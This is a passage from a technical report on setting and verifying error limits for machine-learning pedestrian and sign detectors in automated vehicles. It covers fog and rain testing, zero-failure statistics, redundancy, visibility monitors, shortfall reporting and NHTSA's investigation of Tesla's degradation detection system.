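Meteorologists define fog as visibility below 1,000 metres, so the test covers light fog over the whole 80 metres. At a visibility of 100 metres, it covers only signs within about 23 metres. A car that first detected a sign at that distance could brake gently to a stop only if it were travelling at about 35 km/h or less, even with no reaction time. Engineers could use this result to set a speed limit for fog, which would be more informative than stating that the model tolerates 0.5.

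The conversion is rough. It assumes daylight, fog of even density, and pixel values proportional to the amount of light. It also applies only to the sign, because the formula gives the whole image the same haze, while in real fog a distant hillside fades long before a nearby sign. The formula does not account for headlights lighting up the fog in front of the car at night.

We also cannot tell whether the detector met its robustness requirement, which extends to "high" fog, because Hawkins doesn't say which haze level counts as high. He says such tests may lead the team to renegotiate the requirement, for instance so that the system only has to operate up to a certain level of fog.

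The haze method is more useful for comparing models. Paterson and colleagues tried it on networks that read speed-limit signs in images of 32 by 32 pixels. In clear images, the best network was right 98.8% of the time and another was right 98.4% of the time, but the second network was more accurate above a haze level of about 0.7. Choosing by accuracy in clear images alone would therefore have meant picking the worse network for thick haze.

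Their results also show that such curves can mislead. Both networks classified a blank image as one particular type of sign, so they were "right" about that sign even when it had vanished in the haze. This made recognition of that sign seem almost immune to haze.

Tests at individual haze levels could miss a failure at a level between them. For two small networks, Paterson and colleagues therefore used a program that can prove mathematically that no haze up to a given level changes the network's answer. On all 30 images they checked, it found the same limit as ordinary testing. This suggests that ordinary testing misses few failures caused by haze, at least in small networks.

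### People as the yardstick

Hawkins also says the detector must be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. The haze test does not establish this, because nobody showed the hazy signs to people.

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, developed a way to measure how much an image can change before people's answers are affected. Their rule is that if a change doesn't affect people's answers, it shouldn't affect the network's either. They first needed a scale for how much an image has changed, because filter settings are a poor guide. For example, brightening a photograph can make a car easier to see if the image is dark but harder to see if it is pale.

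On their scale, a change scores 0 if people cannot see it or if it improves the image. Otherwise, its score is 1 minus a standard measure of how much visual information the altered image retains. They then chose eight kinds of change that could cause danger on the road, including blur, frost, low contrast and altered brightness.

About 2,000 online participants each saw an image for a fifth of a second and answered whether it contained a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. Hu and colleagues grouped the answers by the amount of change and looked for the point at which accuracy fell significantly below that for unaltered images. For frost, this point was a change of 0.84. They therefore require that a network's accuracy shall not fall when frost changes the image by up to 0.84. A second requirement is that the network shall not change its answers when frost changes the image by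 up to 0.91. Testers can check this without knowing the correct answers.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 networks, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. This is weak evidence against the networks tested on full-size photographs, whose accuracy fell by about half a percentage point at most. The statistical test was also nearly impossible to pass. ResNet50, a widely used network, recognised 99.5% of the original images correctly and 99.1% of those with added noise. Given the reported uncertainty, it would have needed to score about one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals to pass, which would be more than 100%. The evidence against the seven networks tested on very small images is stronger, since some of them lost up to 8 percentage points.

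Even a drop of half a point may matter, because the score also counts correct "no car" answers. If only one image in 100 contained a car, a network that missed half the cars would lose half a point.

There are good reasons to use people as a reference. Road signs, lane markings and bright clothing suit human eyes, and the new UN rules already compare automated cars with a competent and careful driver. Using a measured human limit also avoids an arbitrary choice of how much fog to include in a test.

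However, the requirement only compares a network's results on altered images with its own results on the originals. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network passes even though it gets one third of the original images and one third of the altered ones right. An engineer would therefore still need a limit on the error rate.

The human limit is also hard to transfer. For frost it was 0.84 on full-size photographs but 0.61 on the very small ones, so a new camera could require a new experiment. The eight changes do not include rain or fog. Showing each image for a fifth of a second probably understates what drivers can see, since they watch a moving scene for several seconds. Drivers also slow down when they see poorly, which an experiment with still images cannot measure.

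Matching human performance may be too modest a goal in the dark, where human drivers do overlook pedestrians and a lidar, which supplies its own light, may not. Human performance is best used as a minimum, so that the car must detect any pedestrian people can easily see. This minimum cannot replace a limit derived from the tolerable accident rate.

### How rain affects the sensors

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments with artificial rain. Rain makes camera images less clear and changes the edges, brightness and contrast of objects. Drops can also stick to the lens. In lidar data, rain adds false points and weakens the echoes from real objects. Rain generally affects radar less, but drops still scatter and weaken its signal.

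The size of the loss is much less certain, and lidar experiments have given different results for how it changes with rain intensity. Kim and colleagues found that both the number of points on a target and the strength of the echoes fell as rain increased from 0 to 50 mm/h. Choe and colleagues, at 20 to 40 mm/h, found weaker echoes but hardly any change in the number of points. Montalban and colleagues tested from 20 to 120 mm/h and found that the number of points fell at medium and high intensities but partly recovered at 120 mm/h. They attributed the recovery to the equipment, because different nozzles had produced different drops.

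These experiments measured sensor data, not missed pedestrians. A detector may still easily find a nearby adult when the lidar loses half its points on him, but it could miss a distant child when the lidar loses only a few. The car maker therefore has to measure its own detector's miss rate in each band of rainfall.

Spray on wet roads also matters, and it degraded lidar data in the recordings Zendel, Huemer and colleagues examined. A rain gauge would not register this spray, so a requirement stated only in mm/h of rainfall does not cover it.

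### Artificial weather and real roads

The cheapest test is to add rain or fog to existing images. Testers can apply 20 levels of haze to the same image of a pedestrian whose position they already know. But if the developers used the same formula for the training images, as may have happened with Hawkins's fog, a good result may show only that the network has learned to handle that formula.

A full simulation can also model how the car responds. Borg and colleagues learned from their simulated braking system that synthetic data particularly limit the validity of negative examples, which are images without a pedestrian. This matters for bad-weather tests, because a reflection on wet asphalt can make the simulated car brake falsely only if someone has built such reflections into the simulator.

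Rain facilities use real water and real sensors, but the setting on the control panel can be misleading. Xia and colleagues cite measurements the ROADVIEW project made at two European sites.

| Site | Setting, mm/h | Measured, mm/h |
|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA, outdoor | 10, 25, 50 | 8.7, 17.4, 31.2 |
| PAVIN, enclosed | 17, 50, 101, 175 | 19, 39, 83, 139 |

A maker who tested at CARISSMA's setting of 50 and then promised safe operation at 50 mm/h would overstate the tested rainfall by 60%. If the taxi's ODD has a limit in mm/h, the testers have to measure the rain themselves.

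Testers also have to measure the rain in the right place. Xia and colleagues took readings at 45 points in a simulated rain area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres and calculated the rainfall along possible test paths. Their two preferred paths were only a few steps apart, but one had almost 40% more rain than the other (11.5 and 8.3 mm/h). They judged each path by how steady its rain was, how closely its drop sizes and speeds resembled those in about 10,000 samples of real rain, and whether a lidar target looked as it did in 728 recordings from real rain.

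The comparison with real recordings is the most valuable of these, since it tests whether artificial rain has the right effect on a sensor. But it covers only the lidar, so a path that passes could still be unrealistic for a camera. The rig is also too short to directly reproduce the signal loss at long range, because a beam that crosses 7 metres of rain meets far fewer drops than one that travels 80 metres to a pedestrian and back.

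Tests on real roads avoid these problems, but testers cannot control the conditions. They cannot arrange for 50 mm/h of rain at dusk with a child at the kerb, or repeat the scene after changing the software. Hoss and colleagues still consider real-world perception tests essential, because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate.

The other methods therefore need to be checked against road data. A team could record pedestrians in natural rain of 8 mm/h, reproduce that rainfall in a test hall, add it artificially to dry images, and compare the detector's miss rates. If the three rates agreed, the team could reasonably use the hall and the added rain at similar intensities. It would have much less reason to trust them at 50 mm/h, because the hall may need different nozzles to produce that much water, and Montalban's experiment suggests that changing the nozzles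 alone can reverse a trend.

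## Can testing show that an error limit is met?

Once testers have suitable roads, weather and recordings, they must decide how much testing is enough. A detector that finds 1,000 pedestrians in a row could still miss one in 2,000 in the long run. A formula gives the minimum amount of testing for any limit. For the strictest limits, that minimum is more than a maker can do before release. Engineers therefore look for other evidence, but they disagree about how far it can replace testing.

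### The zero-failure rule

Suppose an error occurs at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Testers who have seen none can ask how high the true rate could be before their clean result becomes implausible. By convention, they choose the rate at which only 5% of such tests would be clean:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3/T

After T hours without the error, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/T. Likewise, after n independent encounters without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3/n.

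The driverless taxi, whose invented limits follow from its acceptance criterion, would need the following:

- To show at most 10^-7 serious collisions an hour, the maker needs 3 × 10^7 hours without one. A single car driving day and night would take about 3,400 years.
- To show at most 5 × 10^-5 misses per critical encounter, it needs 60,000 independent encounters without a miss. With one such encounter in 100 hours, that means 6 million hours on the road. On a test track with 100 staged encounters a day, it means 600 days.

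Some limits are easy to test. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a lane-keeping system that a driver supervises, with a tolerable rate of one failure in 1,000 hours. Under the rule, the system must run for 3,000 hours without a failure, which ten test cars could do in a few weeks. Testing becomes difficult when no driver supervises the system and the limit is thousands of times stricter.

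A miss during the test does not prove that the detector breaks its limit, but it makes the test longer.

| Misses during the test | Encounters needed to show at most 5 × 10^-5 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 126,000 |
| 5 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 339,000 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they extend the test after each miss until the results fit a row, they give a poor detector several chances to pass, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

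Even a detector that misses half as many pedestrians as the limit allows has only a 22% chance of passing a test that requires 60,000 encounters without a miss. To have a 95% chance, its miss rate would have to be almost 60 times lower than the limit. A maker who expects a detector to be only slightly better than the limit therefore has to plan a longer test that permits some misses.

### A separate limit for each condition

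Setting a separate limit for each condition increases the amount of testing needed. The taxi's limits for daylight and darkness, about 6.3 × 10^-5 and 4.2 × 10^-5, require 48,000 and 72,000 clean encounters, or 120,000 in total if the tests are staged. In ordinary driving, only a fifth of the taxi's encounters happen in darkness, so testers would need 360,000 encounters to get 72,000 in darkness. At one encounter per 100 hours, that would take 36 million hours of driving.

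Testing in rare weather requires even more driving. If dense fog accounts for 1% of encounters and the limit there is 5 × 10^-5, ordinary driving must include 6 million encounters to produce enough in fog. Applying the same limit to each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions in Hawkins's stop-sign example would take more than 100 million encounters, even if testers could stage every one.

The 95% confidence level also applies to each test separately. If a maker tests twelve conditions and the detector is just over the limit in all of them, the chance that at least one test wrongly passes is 46%. To keep that chance at 5%, the maker would need about 110,000 error-free encounters per condition instead of 60,000.

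### An example from training slides

Mickle and Nelson's slides on ISO/PAS 8800 show how a team might refine an error limit. The original requirement is that the probability of two consecutive misses of a nearby pedestrian shall be below 10^-6 per hour. According to the slide, such a probability may not be computable for machine learning because the input space is too complex. The refined version therefore requires that the network not produce two consecutive misses of a nearby pedestrian in 10^8 hours of driving, and that the team demonstrate sufficient diversity, meaning different types of pedestrian.

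The slide prints "108 hours", but it also prints 10^-6 as "10-6", so the intended figure is almost certainly 10^8. The zero-failure rule supports this reading, because 108 hours of testing without a failure would still allow a rate of up to 0.028 an hour, about 28,000 times the original limit.

With 10^8 hours, however, the refined requirement is far stricter than the original. Observing no events in that time would support a bound of 3 × 10^-8 an hour, about 33 times lower than the original limit. Only 3 million hours without an event would have been enough to support that limit. A detector that exactly met it would produce about 100 of these events in 10^8 hours. One ten times better would still produce about ten, and would have less than one chance in 20,000 of producing none.

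A maker could want such a margin, but the slide does not mention one. The refinement also does not remove the problem it is meant to solve, because counting events over hours of driving still estimates the probability that may not be computable. A fleet of 10,000 taxis, each driving ten hours a day, would take 1,000 days to drive 10^8 hours.

Even the original limit is strict. The pedestrian detector in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, missed 0.18% of people within 50 metres. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and a tenth of them show a pedestrian within that distance, or 3,600 images an hour. If misses were independent, the detector would miss twice in a row about once every 86 hours, which is nearly 12,000 times the rate the limit allows. Real misses tend to cluster, so the true rate would probably be higher.

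The requirement for diversity matters because the number of test hours does not show how well the detector handles each type of pedestrian. Suppose the taxi's detector has no misses in 60,000 encounters, 600 of which involve people in wheelchairs. For those 600, the upper bound on the miss rate is 3/600, or one in 200, which is 100 times the limit. The detector could therefore have a serious weakness with wheelchairs and still produce the same overall result. But "sufficient diversity" does not specify how many types of pedestrian the data must include, or how many examples of each. The team could make the requirement something an assessor can check by listing the types and setting a minimum number of encounters and a miss limit for each.

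### Three classic objections

Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody can measure the failure rate of life-critical software when the limit is as low as those in aviation. Showing that software meets a limit of 10^-9 failures an hour would take 3 × 10^9 hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. They also rejected the popular workaround of running several independently written versions and multiplying their failure rates. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the versions fail independently, and proving that at such low rates takes as much testing as measuring the combined system's failure rate directly.

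Littlewood and Strigini, also in 1993, considered an observer who starts with no strong opinion about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for T hours without failing. She should give it only about an even chance of surviving another T hours. To be 90% confident that it will survive the next 10 million hours, she would need to have seen it run for 90 million hours without failure. They concluded that a test of practical length can justify great confidence only in someone who already had good reason to be confident.

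Kalra and Paddock applied the arithmetic to driving in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse, a maker would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a maker that builds the car first and then tries to measure its failure rate by driving it will need a large fleet and many years. The paper calls this the "Approval Trap". The replies to the objection all add information that plain test driving doesn't provide.

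### Starting from earlier evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference lets engineers combine a clean test with what they already have reason to believe. Suppose they are confident to a degree θ that the taxi's serious-collision rate is at most 10^-8 an hour, ten times better than its limit of 10^-7. The method then assumes the least favourable case that fits this belief. If the taxi is good, its rate is exactly 10^-8, and if it isn't, its rate is only just above 10^-7, where a clean test is most likely to mislead. After T clean hours, their confidence that the limit holds is:

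θ × e^(−T/10^8) / [θ × e^(−T/10^8) + (1 − θ) × e^(−T/10^7)]

The table gives the clean hours needed to reach 95% confidence.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 10^-8 | Clean hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 × 10^7 |
| 80% | 1.7 × 10^7 |
| 90% | 8.3 × 10^6 |
| 94% | 2.1 × 10^6 |
| 95% | None |

Good earlier evidence can cut the testing by a factor of four or more. But the table also supports Littlewood and Strigini, because the large savings require engineers to be nearly certain before testing starts. A maker could justify being 90% certain about a simple program with a long service record. For a new neural network, it is hard to see what would justify that figure, since nobody has established how much careful development reduces dangerous misses.

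### Testing the sensors separately

BMW's engineers rely mainly on redundancy to avoid this problem. In an example with three sensors that vote, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* estimates from 1,000 pedestrian encounters that the vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000. Testing the complete car would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so measuring the sensors separately reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

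The saving again depends on the sensors failing independently, so Butler and Finelli's objection applies here too. Even if no two sensors missed the same person in the 1,000 encounters, the zero-failure rule would still allow a joint miss rate of three in 1,000, about 270 times the estimate.

Measuring the dependence directly cancels the saving in testing. Suppose the taxi's network misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a radar must catch at least 95% of those people to keep the pair's miss rate within 5 × 10^-5. Showing this with 95% confidence requires the radar to catch 59 out of 59 people the network missed. Collecting those 59 misses takes about 59,000 encounters, almost exactly as many as testing the whole car.

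Engineers can collect misses faster by staging scenes that they know give the network trouble, but they then have to argue that the staged misses resemble the ones on the road. The framework instead models the dependence between sensors. It estimates each sensor's performance separately for each hazardous situation and runs simulations with the combined model. This is better than assuming independence, but the model can include only the shared causes that somebody has thought of or found in the data.

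### Measuring distances instead of counting misses

A test that records only "detected" or "missed" wastes information. If the testers also record how far the car was from the object when the detector first picked it up, they can see when the detector came close to failing, even in tests where it misses nothing.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses invented data to explain how to plan such tests. Engineers want to know how four factors affect the distance at which a sensor detects a vehicle partly blocking the lane: the vehicle's offset, its angle, the speed of the approaching car, and rain. In the first plan, they run 100 experiments, changing one factor at a time, and find that offset and speed matter but the angle apparently does not. In the second plan, they test all 16 combinations of high and low values six times each, for a total of 96 experiments. They now find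 that the angle matters a great deal, and the uncertainty of their estimates shrinks by about a third.

The difference arises because, in the formula used to invent the data, the angle has a large effect at high speed and none at low speed. The first plan varied the angle only at low speed, so no number of repetitions would have revealed the problem.

These methods make it practical to study many conditions without proving the full limit in each. They are less useful for the rarest misses, because a curve that fits ordinary distances may not describe a person the network never detects. If the network could not detect one pedestrian in 1,000 for some unrelated reason, 96 experiments would have only a 9% chance of including such a case.

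### Simulation and fleet data

*Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) describes an approval procedure for Singapore that concentrates testing on dangerous situations. Engineers break recorded traffic into events, estimate how often each speed or distance occurs, and generate simulated scenarios mainly from the dangerous extremes. They repeat some of these scenarios on a test track and on real roads.

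An invented example shows how much this can reduce testing. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a pedestrian in a dark coat, a wet road and oncoming headlights, and the taxi's detector misses 2% of those pedestrians. A test of 60,000 ordinary encounters would include about 60 such pedestrians and probably one miss. A simulation of 3,000 encounters, all of this kind, would produce about 60 misses and place the miss rate between roughly 1.5% and 2.5%. Multiplying the 2% miss rate by the condition's frequency gives about 2 × 10^-5 such misses per encounter overall.

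But this uses two fifths of the taxi's limit of 5 × 10^-5 and leaves 3 × 10^-5 for everything else. Showing that the detector stays below this remaining limit in all other conditions takes 100,000 error-free encounters. Simulation can measure a known weakness quickly, but it cannot reduce the testing needed to rule out unknown ones. Its accuracy also depends on how realistic the simulator is and on knowing how common the condition is.

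Cars in service provide many real encounters. The fleet of 10,000 taxis would drive 3 × 10^7 hours in 300 days. But the public would bear the risk before the evidence was available. If the true rate of serious collisions were ten times the limit, about 30 would happen in that time. A maker can reduce this risk by starting with a small fleet and expanding it as the cars accumulate hours without a serious collision. Ploeg and colleagues require makers to upload driving data almost immediately after approval, so that the authorities can keep checking the cars' safety.

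*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* uses data from older cars to estimate how often dangerous situations arise, but not how well the new sensors will perform in them. To estimate that, BMW's engineers need a second fleet with the new sensors, and test-track experiments for situations too rare to meet by chance.

### What breaks the statistics

The zero-failure rule assumes independent tests, correct labels, realistic conditions and an unchanged detector. Violating any of these can make a reassuring number worthless.

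Images from one encounter are not independent. At ten images a second, 60,000 images are only 100 minutes of video. If each encounter lasts five seconds, that is 1,200 encounters, which support a bound of one miss in 400, or 50 times the taxi's limit. Separate encounters can also be too alike to count as independent. If a track test runs thousands of encounters with the same ten dummies on the same stretch of road, much of its evidence is repeated.

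Label errors matter more as the limit gets stricter. Suppose annotators overlook 1% of the pedestrians in the recordings, mostly poorly lit, distant or partly hidden ones, and the detector misses half of these but finds everyone else. It then misses about one pedestrian in 200, but the test shows no misses because the missed pedestrians were never labelled. Testers usually recheck every apparent miss and correct the label if the "pedestrian" was a post. If they do not look equally hard for people missing from the labels, their corrections can only improve the score.

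The test conditions also have to match those in service. Burton calls the measured failure rate a proxy for the real one, because it counts every test input equally, however common that input is on the road. In principle, a car could keep its test results valid by recognising images unlike those its developers used. In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) tested three methods of doing this on four networks trained to recognise ten kinds of object in tiny photographs.

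When set to reject 95% of photographs from an unfamiliar collection, the methods also rejected 46% to 72% of the familiar ones. Images of house numbers were easier to tell apart from familiar images for some networks, and the methods rejected 10% to 67% of the familiar images in that test. Results varied most for random noise. One combination of network and method rejected only 0.5% of familiar images, but with another network all three methods had to reject at least 97%, because they gave the noise higher familiarity scores than real photographs. These figures show that a maker has to test such a safeguard on several kinds of unfamiliar input before relying on it, but they do not predict how a current car would perform, because the networks and methods are old and the images were not road scenes.

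Retraining creates a new detector, and hours driven without a miss using the old one do not automatically count towards the new one's test. The taxi fleet would need 60 days to drive the 6 million hours that the miss limit requires. If the maker released a retrained detector every month, each version would be replaced before it completed the test.

Developers can recover some of this evidence by recording the raw sensor data and running each new version on it, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* recommends for its experiments. This works for detection only until the car reacts, because a different reaction would have produced different images. Developers also need new recordings for the final test. If they retrain the network until it finds the three pedestrians it missed in a test set, a perfect score on that set shows only that they fixed those three cases.

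### A pass mark or part of an argument

An error limit is useful as a pass mark because an assessor can check a number, and a maker under pressure to release a car cannot explain it away as easily as a written judgement. In *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the design passes validation if the estimated remaining risk is below the tolerated risk. This is still a comparison of two numbers, although the risk estimate combines experiments, field data, simulation and expert knowledge, not just a test score.

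Koopman and Widen object to judging safety by one overall number. In one of their examples, a robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of her, and then dragged her as it pulled over. A test of how often the car brakes for people in front of it would not cover this, because she was already underneath. Another robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus while its software was tracking only the front half. A company could have few accidents on average and still be at fault for specific defects like these. The American regulator NHTSA has likewise historically looked for patterns of harm from particular defects rather than considering a vehicle's net risk.

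An average can also hide who bears the risk. Koopman and Widen point out that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district.

Burton accepts that machine learning needs statistical arguments about its failure rate, but doubts that any one kind of evidence can be convincing by itself. He describes four kinds, and the table shows how they apply to the pedestrian detector.

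| Kind of evidence | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct measurement of the failure rate | No misses in 60,000 encounters |
| Tests of specific weaknesses | Misses rarely last for several images, and when the network reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time |
| Measures that work while the car drives | The radar catches a known share of the people the network misses |
| Measures during design | The developers chose training images that cover the whole ODD |

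Each kind has its own target, and engineers infer from all of them together that the system meets its acceptance criterion. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith" that good evidence should make as small as possible. He doesn't offer a way to measure the leap, so two competent assessors could reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

ISO/PAS 8800 requires an assurance argument. According to Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, this consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the reasoning that connects them. Abbaspour and colleagues place both building this argument and defining the requirements at the start of the AI safety life cycle. Starting early is sensible, because a team that waits until after training to ask what evidence it needs may find that it has already used its best recordings to train the network.

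The specification has a clause on "The role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments", but ISO publishes only its title for free. Mickle and Nelson's pedestrian example uses both, combining a count of errors with a demand for diversity. The count estimates the error rate, and the qualitative evidence supports the assumptions that make the estimate meaningful.

| Assumption behind "no misses in 60,000 encounters" | Evidence that could support it |
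|---|---|
| The encounters were independent | Numbers of different people, streets and days |
| They resembled those in service | A comparison with the city's weather, lighting and pedestrians |
| The labels were correct | A second team's labels for a random sample, including images marked as empty |
| The car runs the network that the testers examined | Version records, and a comparison of the two networks' outputs |

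The example argument in ISO's August 2024 draft follows a similar principle. It includes "assurance claim points", where the team separately justifies an assumption, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning. An assessor can then challenge the weakest point instead of arguing about the final number.

It is still difficult to connect the safety argument for an AI component to the argument for the whole vehicle. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises earlier work that includes statistical evidence and robustness checks in a safety case, because that work does not fully explain how the machine-learning part fits into the case for the system. For the taxi, the two arguments are connected by the calculation that converted a tolerable accident rate into a limit of one miss in 20,000 encounters. An error in that calculation could go unnoticed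 even if the detector passed every test.

A bad test result should therefore count for more than a good one. A detector that clearly exceeds its error limit has failed, whatever its developers argue, but a passing result is only as reliable as the assumptions behind the test. Those assumptions can also stop being true after release, for example when the city changes its street lighting or the maker retrains the network, so ISO includes a clause on periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument while the cars are in use.

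## What happens when the AI component cannot meet its requirement?

When a pedestrian detector exceeds its error limit, the AI team first tries to improve it. According to Hawkins, poor verification results may lead to extra refined requirements, design changes, more data, or a renegotiation of the requirements that the vehicle's engineers allocated. The AI team can do the first three by itself, but renegotiation has to involve the other engineers who decide on changes that might make up for a weak detector, such as a slower car or a second sensor.

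### Reporting the shortfall

ISO/PAS 8800 requires the AI team to report any shortfalls. Hawkins lists a document for this that records the known insufficiencies and the parts of the input space they affect. The team must also analyse which features of the surroundings trigger the insufficiencies, so that the vehicle's engineers can take countermeasures.

Those engineers could not tell from an entry that reads "weak in fog" at what visibility the car should slow down, or how much a radar would have to contribute. The table shows a more useful entry for the driverless taxi, with invented figures.

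| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | At most one pedestrian missed in 20,000 critical encounters, in each band of visibility |
| Where the detector fails | Dense fog, with visibility of 50 to 100 metres |
| Test result | 40 misses in 2,000 staged encounters (2%), or 400 times the limit |
| How it fails | It found all 40 people eventually, but only at 15 to 20 metres, too late to stop from 50 km/h |
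| Where it meets the limit | Visibility above 100 metres, with one miss in 50,000 encounters |
| Not yet known | Whether headlights shining into fog at night make it worse |

### Choosing a response to dense fog

If dense fog is present in 0.5% of the taxi's critical encounters, it adds 0.005 × 0.02 = 10^-4 misses per encounter to the roughly 2 × 10^-5 from all other conditions. The total is about 1.2 × 10^-4, more than twice the limit of 5 × 10^-5, so the detector fails the requirement on average as well as in fog.

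The quickest remedy is to narrow the ODD and keep the taxis off the road when visibility is below 100 metres, because nobody has to retrain or rebuild anything. If such fog fills 0.5% of operating hours, a fleet of 10,000 taxis that each drive ten hours a day loses 500 hours a day on average. Those lost hours would be concentrated in a few foggy mornings, when the whole city would be without taxis. The restriction also doesn't help a taxi that is already carrying passengers when the fog forms.

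Driving more slowly may keep the service running. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the taxi needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 10 metres from 30 km/h. At 30 km/h it would have stopped for all 40 of the people it found late. However, 2,000 encounters without a miss only support a miss rate below about one in 670, so the team would still need far more tests in fog to show that the slower taxi meets its limit. Trips would also take longer, and a driver coming up behind might not expect such a slow car in fog.

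A different sensor could find the people the camera misses. Lidar is a doubtful choice because fog weakens it too. In dense fog the network misses 2% of people and the limit is 5 × 10^-5, so a radar would have to find all but one in 400 of the people the network misses. If the radar missed 1% of them, the two sensors together would miss people at four times the limit. The maker would also have to pay for a radar in every car and deal with its false alarms, and an over-the-air update could not add one to cars already in service.

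Engineers can sometimes cover a small shortfall by allocating a larger share of the tolerable risk to missed pedestrians, but this shortfall is too large. With 0.01 critical encounters an hour, 1.2 × 10^-4 misses per encounter and a one-in-ten chance that a miss ends in a serious collision, misses would cause 1.2 × 10^-7 serious collisions an hour, which is more than the 10^-7 the maker tolerates from all causes together. Even if the total had stayed within that limit, people who walk in fog would have borne most of the extra risk.

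The last resort is to drop the function. For the taxi, this means no service. For automatic emergency braking in an ordinary car, it would mean switching the system off in fog, which could do harm. The driver also sees badly in fog, and a system that still detects 98% of pedestrians in time could save some whom the driver overlooks, as long as they do not rely on it and it rarely brakes unnecessarily. Two vehicle teams could therefore reasonably make opposite decisions based on the same report about the same detector.

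A sensible plan would be for the taxi to drive at 30 km/h in dense fog and stop somewhere safe if visibility falls below 50 metres, since nobody has tested the detector in fog that thick. Both measures depend on the taxi recognising the fog.

### Limits for the monitor

A monitor is a part of the system that checks whether conditions or inputs are still suitable for the AI component. For fog, it might measure the image's contrast, compare the camera's output with another sensor's, or estimate how much the image differs from the training images. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the AI team to identify safety requirements for such measures, which protect people while the car is driving. A monitor can overlook fog or report fog that isn't there, so both errors need limits.

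How often the monitor may overlook dense fog depends on how the vehicle's engineers wrote the original limit. If the limit of one miss in 20,000 applies to dense fog alone, the monitor may overlook the fog in only one foggy encounter out of 400. If the limit applies only to the average over all weather, the monitor may overlook it in 30% of foggy encounters. Both figures assume that the taxi handles recognised fog safely and that the detector performs no worse in fog the monitor overlooks than in other dense fog. The second assumption is risky if the monitor and detector use the same camera, because an image that causes one to fail may also cause the other to fail.

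The monitor also has to react early enough. A driver who needs four seconds to take over travels 56 metres in that time at 50 km/h, more than half the distance she can see at the edge of dense fog. A driverless taxi can respond at once, but slowing gently from 50 to 30 km/h at 2 m/s² still takes about 31 metres.

False alarms are a problem mainly because fog is rare. Suppose the monitor checks for fog every minute, detects nearly all dense fog, and wrongly reports fog in 1% of clear minutes. Two thirds of its alarms will be false, and the fleet will have about 60,000 false alarms a day. Passengers might put up with slowing to 30 km/h for an occasional minute, but nobody would accept that many taxis stopping in traffic. The limit on false alarms should therefore depend on what the car does in response.

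False alarms were a problem for the safety cage in SMIRK, the simulated braking system, and for the methods that Henriksson and colleagues tested. More recently, an American investigation has examined how well the monitor in Tesla's cars recognises glare and other causes of poor visibility on public roads.

### Tesla's warning system for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) drives the car under the driver's supervision and relies only on cameras to detect the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it also introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when the cameras' view is impaired. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises the first stage of an investigation into this system. The regulator opened the investigation on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes, and by March 2026 it had identified nine,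 one of them fatal.

The conditions were ordinary, such as glare and particles in the air. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise that its view was impaired, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor, which is meant to guard against failures of the detector, had thus failed along with it.

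Tesla began working on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened the previous November. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. This suggests that the update would leave many of the known failures uncorrected, but it is not a detection rate, because a file of crashes leaves out drives in which the monitor gave a good warning. Tesla has claimed publicly that a "direct photon-counting" technique eliminates the effect of glare. At the time of its summary, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

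On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it either closes an investigation or seeks a recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported in October that the analysis was still under way and covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the website Electrek, describes 24 requests for information that NHTSA sent Tesla on 2 July. One is for material related to an internal document whose name translates roughly as "radar saves us". NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change that turned the degradation alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. If that account is right, the investigation covers both when the warning came and how noticeable it was.

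The public documents do not include Tesla's requirements for the monitor. They give no level of visibility at which it should react, no minimum warning time and no permitted share of missed cases. Without these, an outsider cannot tell whether the monitor failed to meet its requirement or met one that was too weak.

### Waymo's flooded roads and closed freeways

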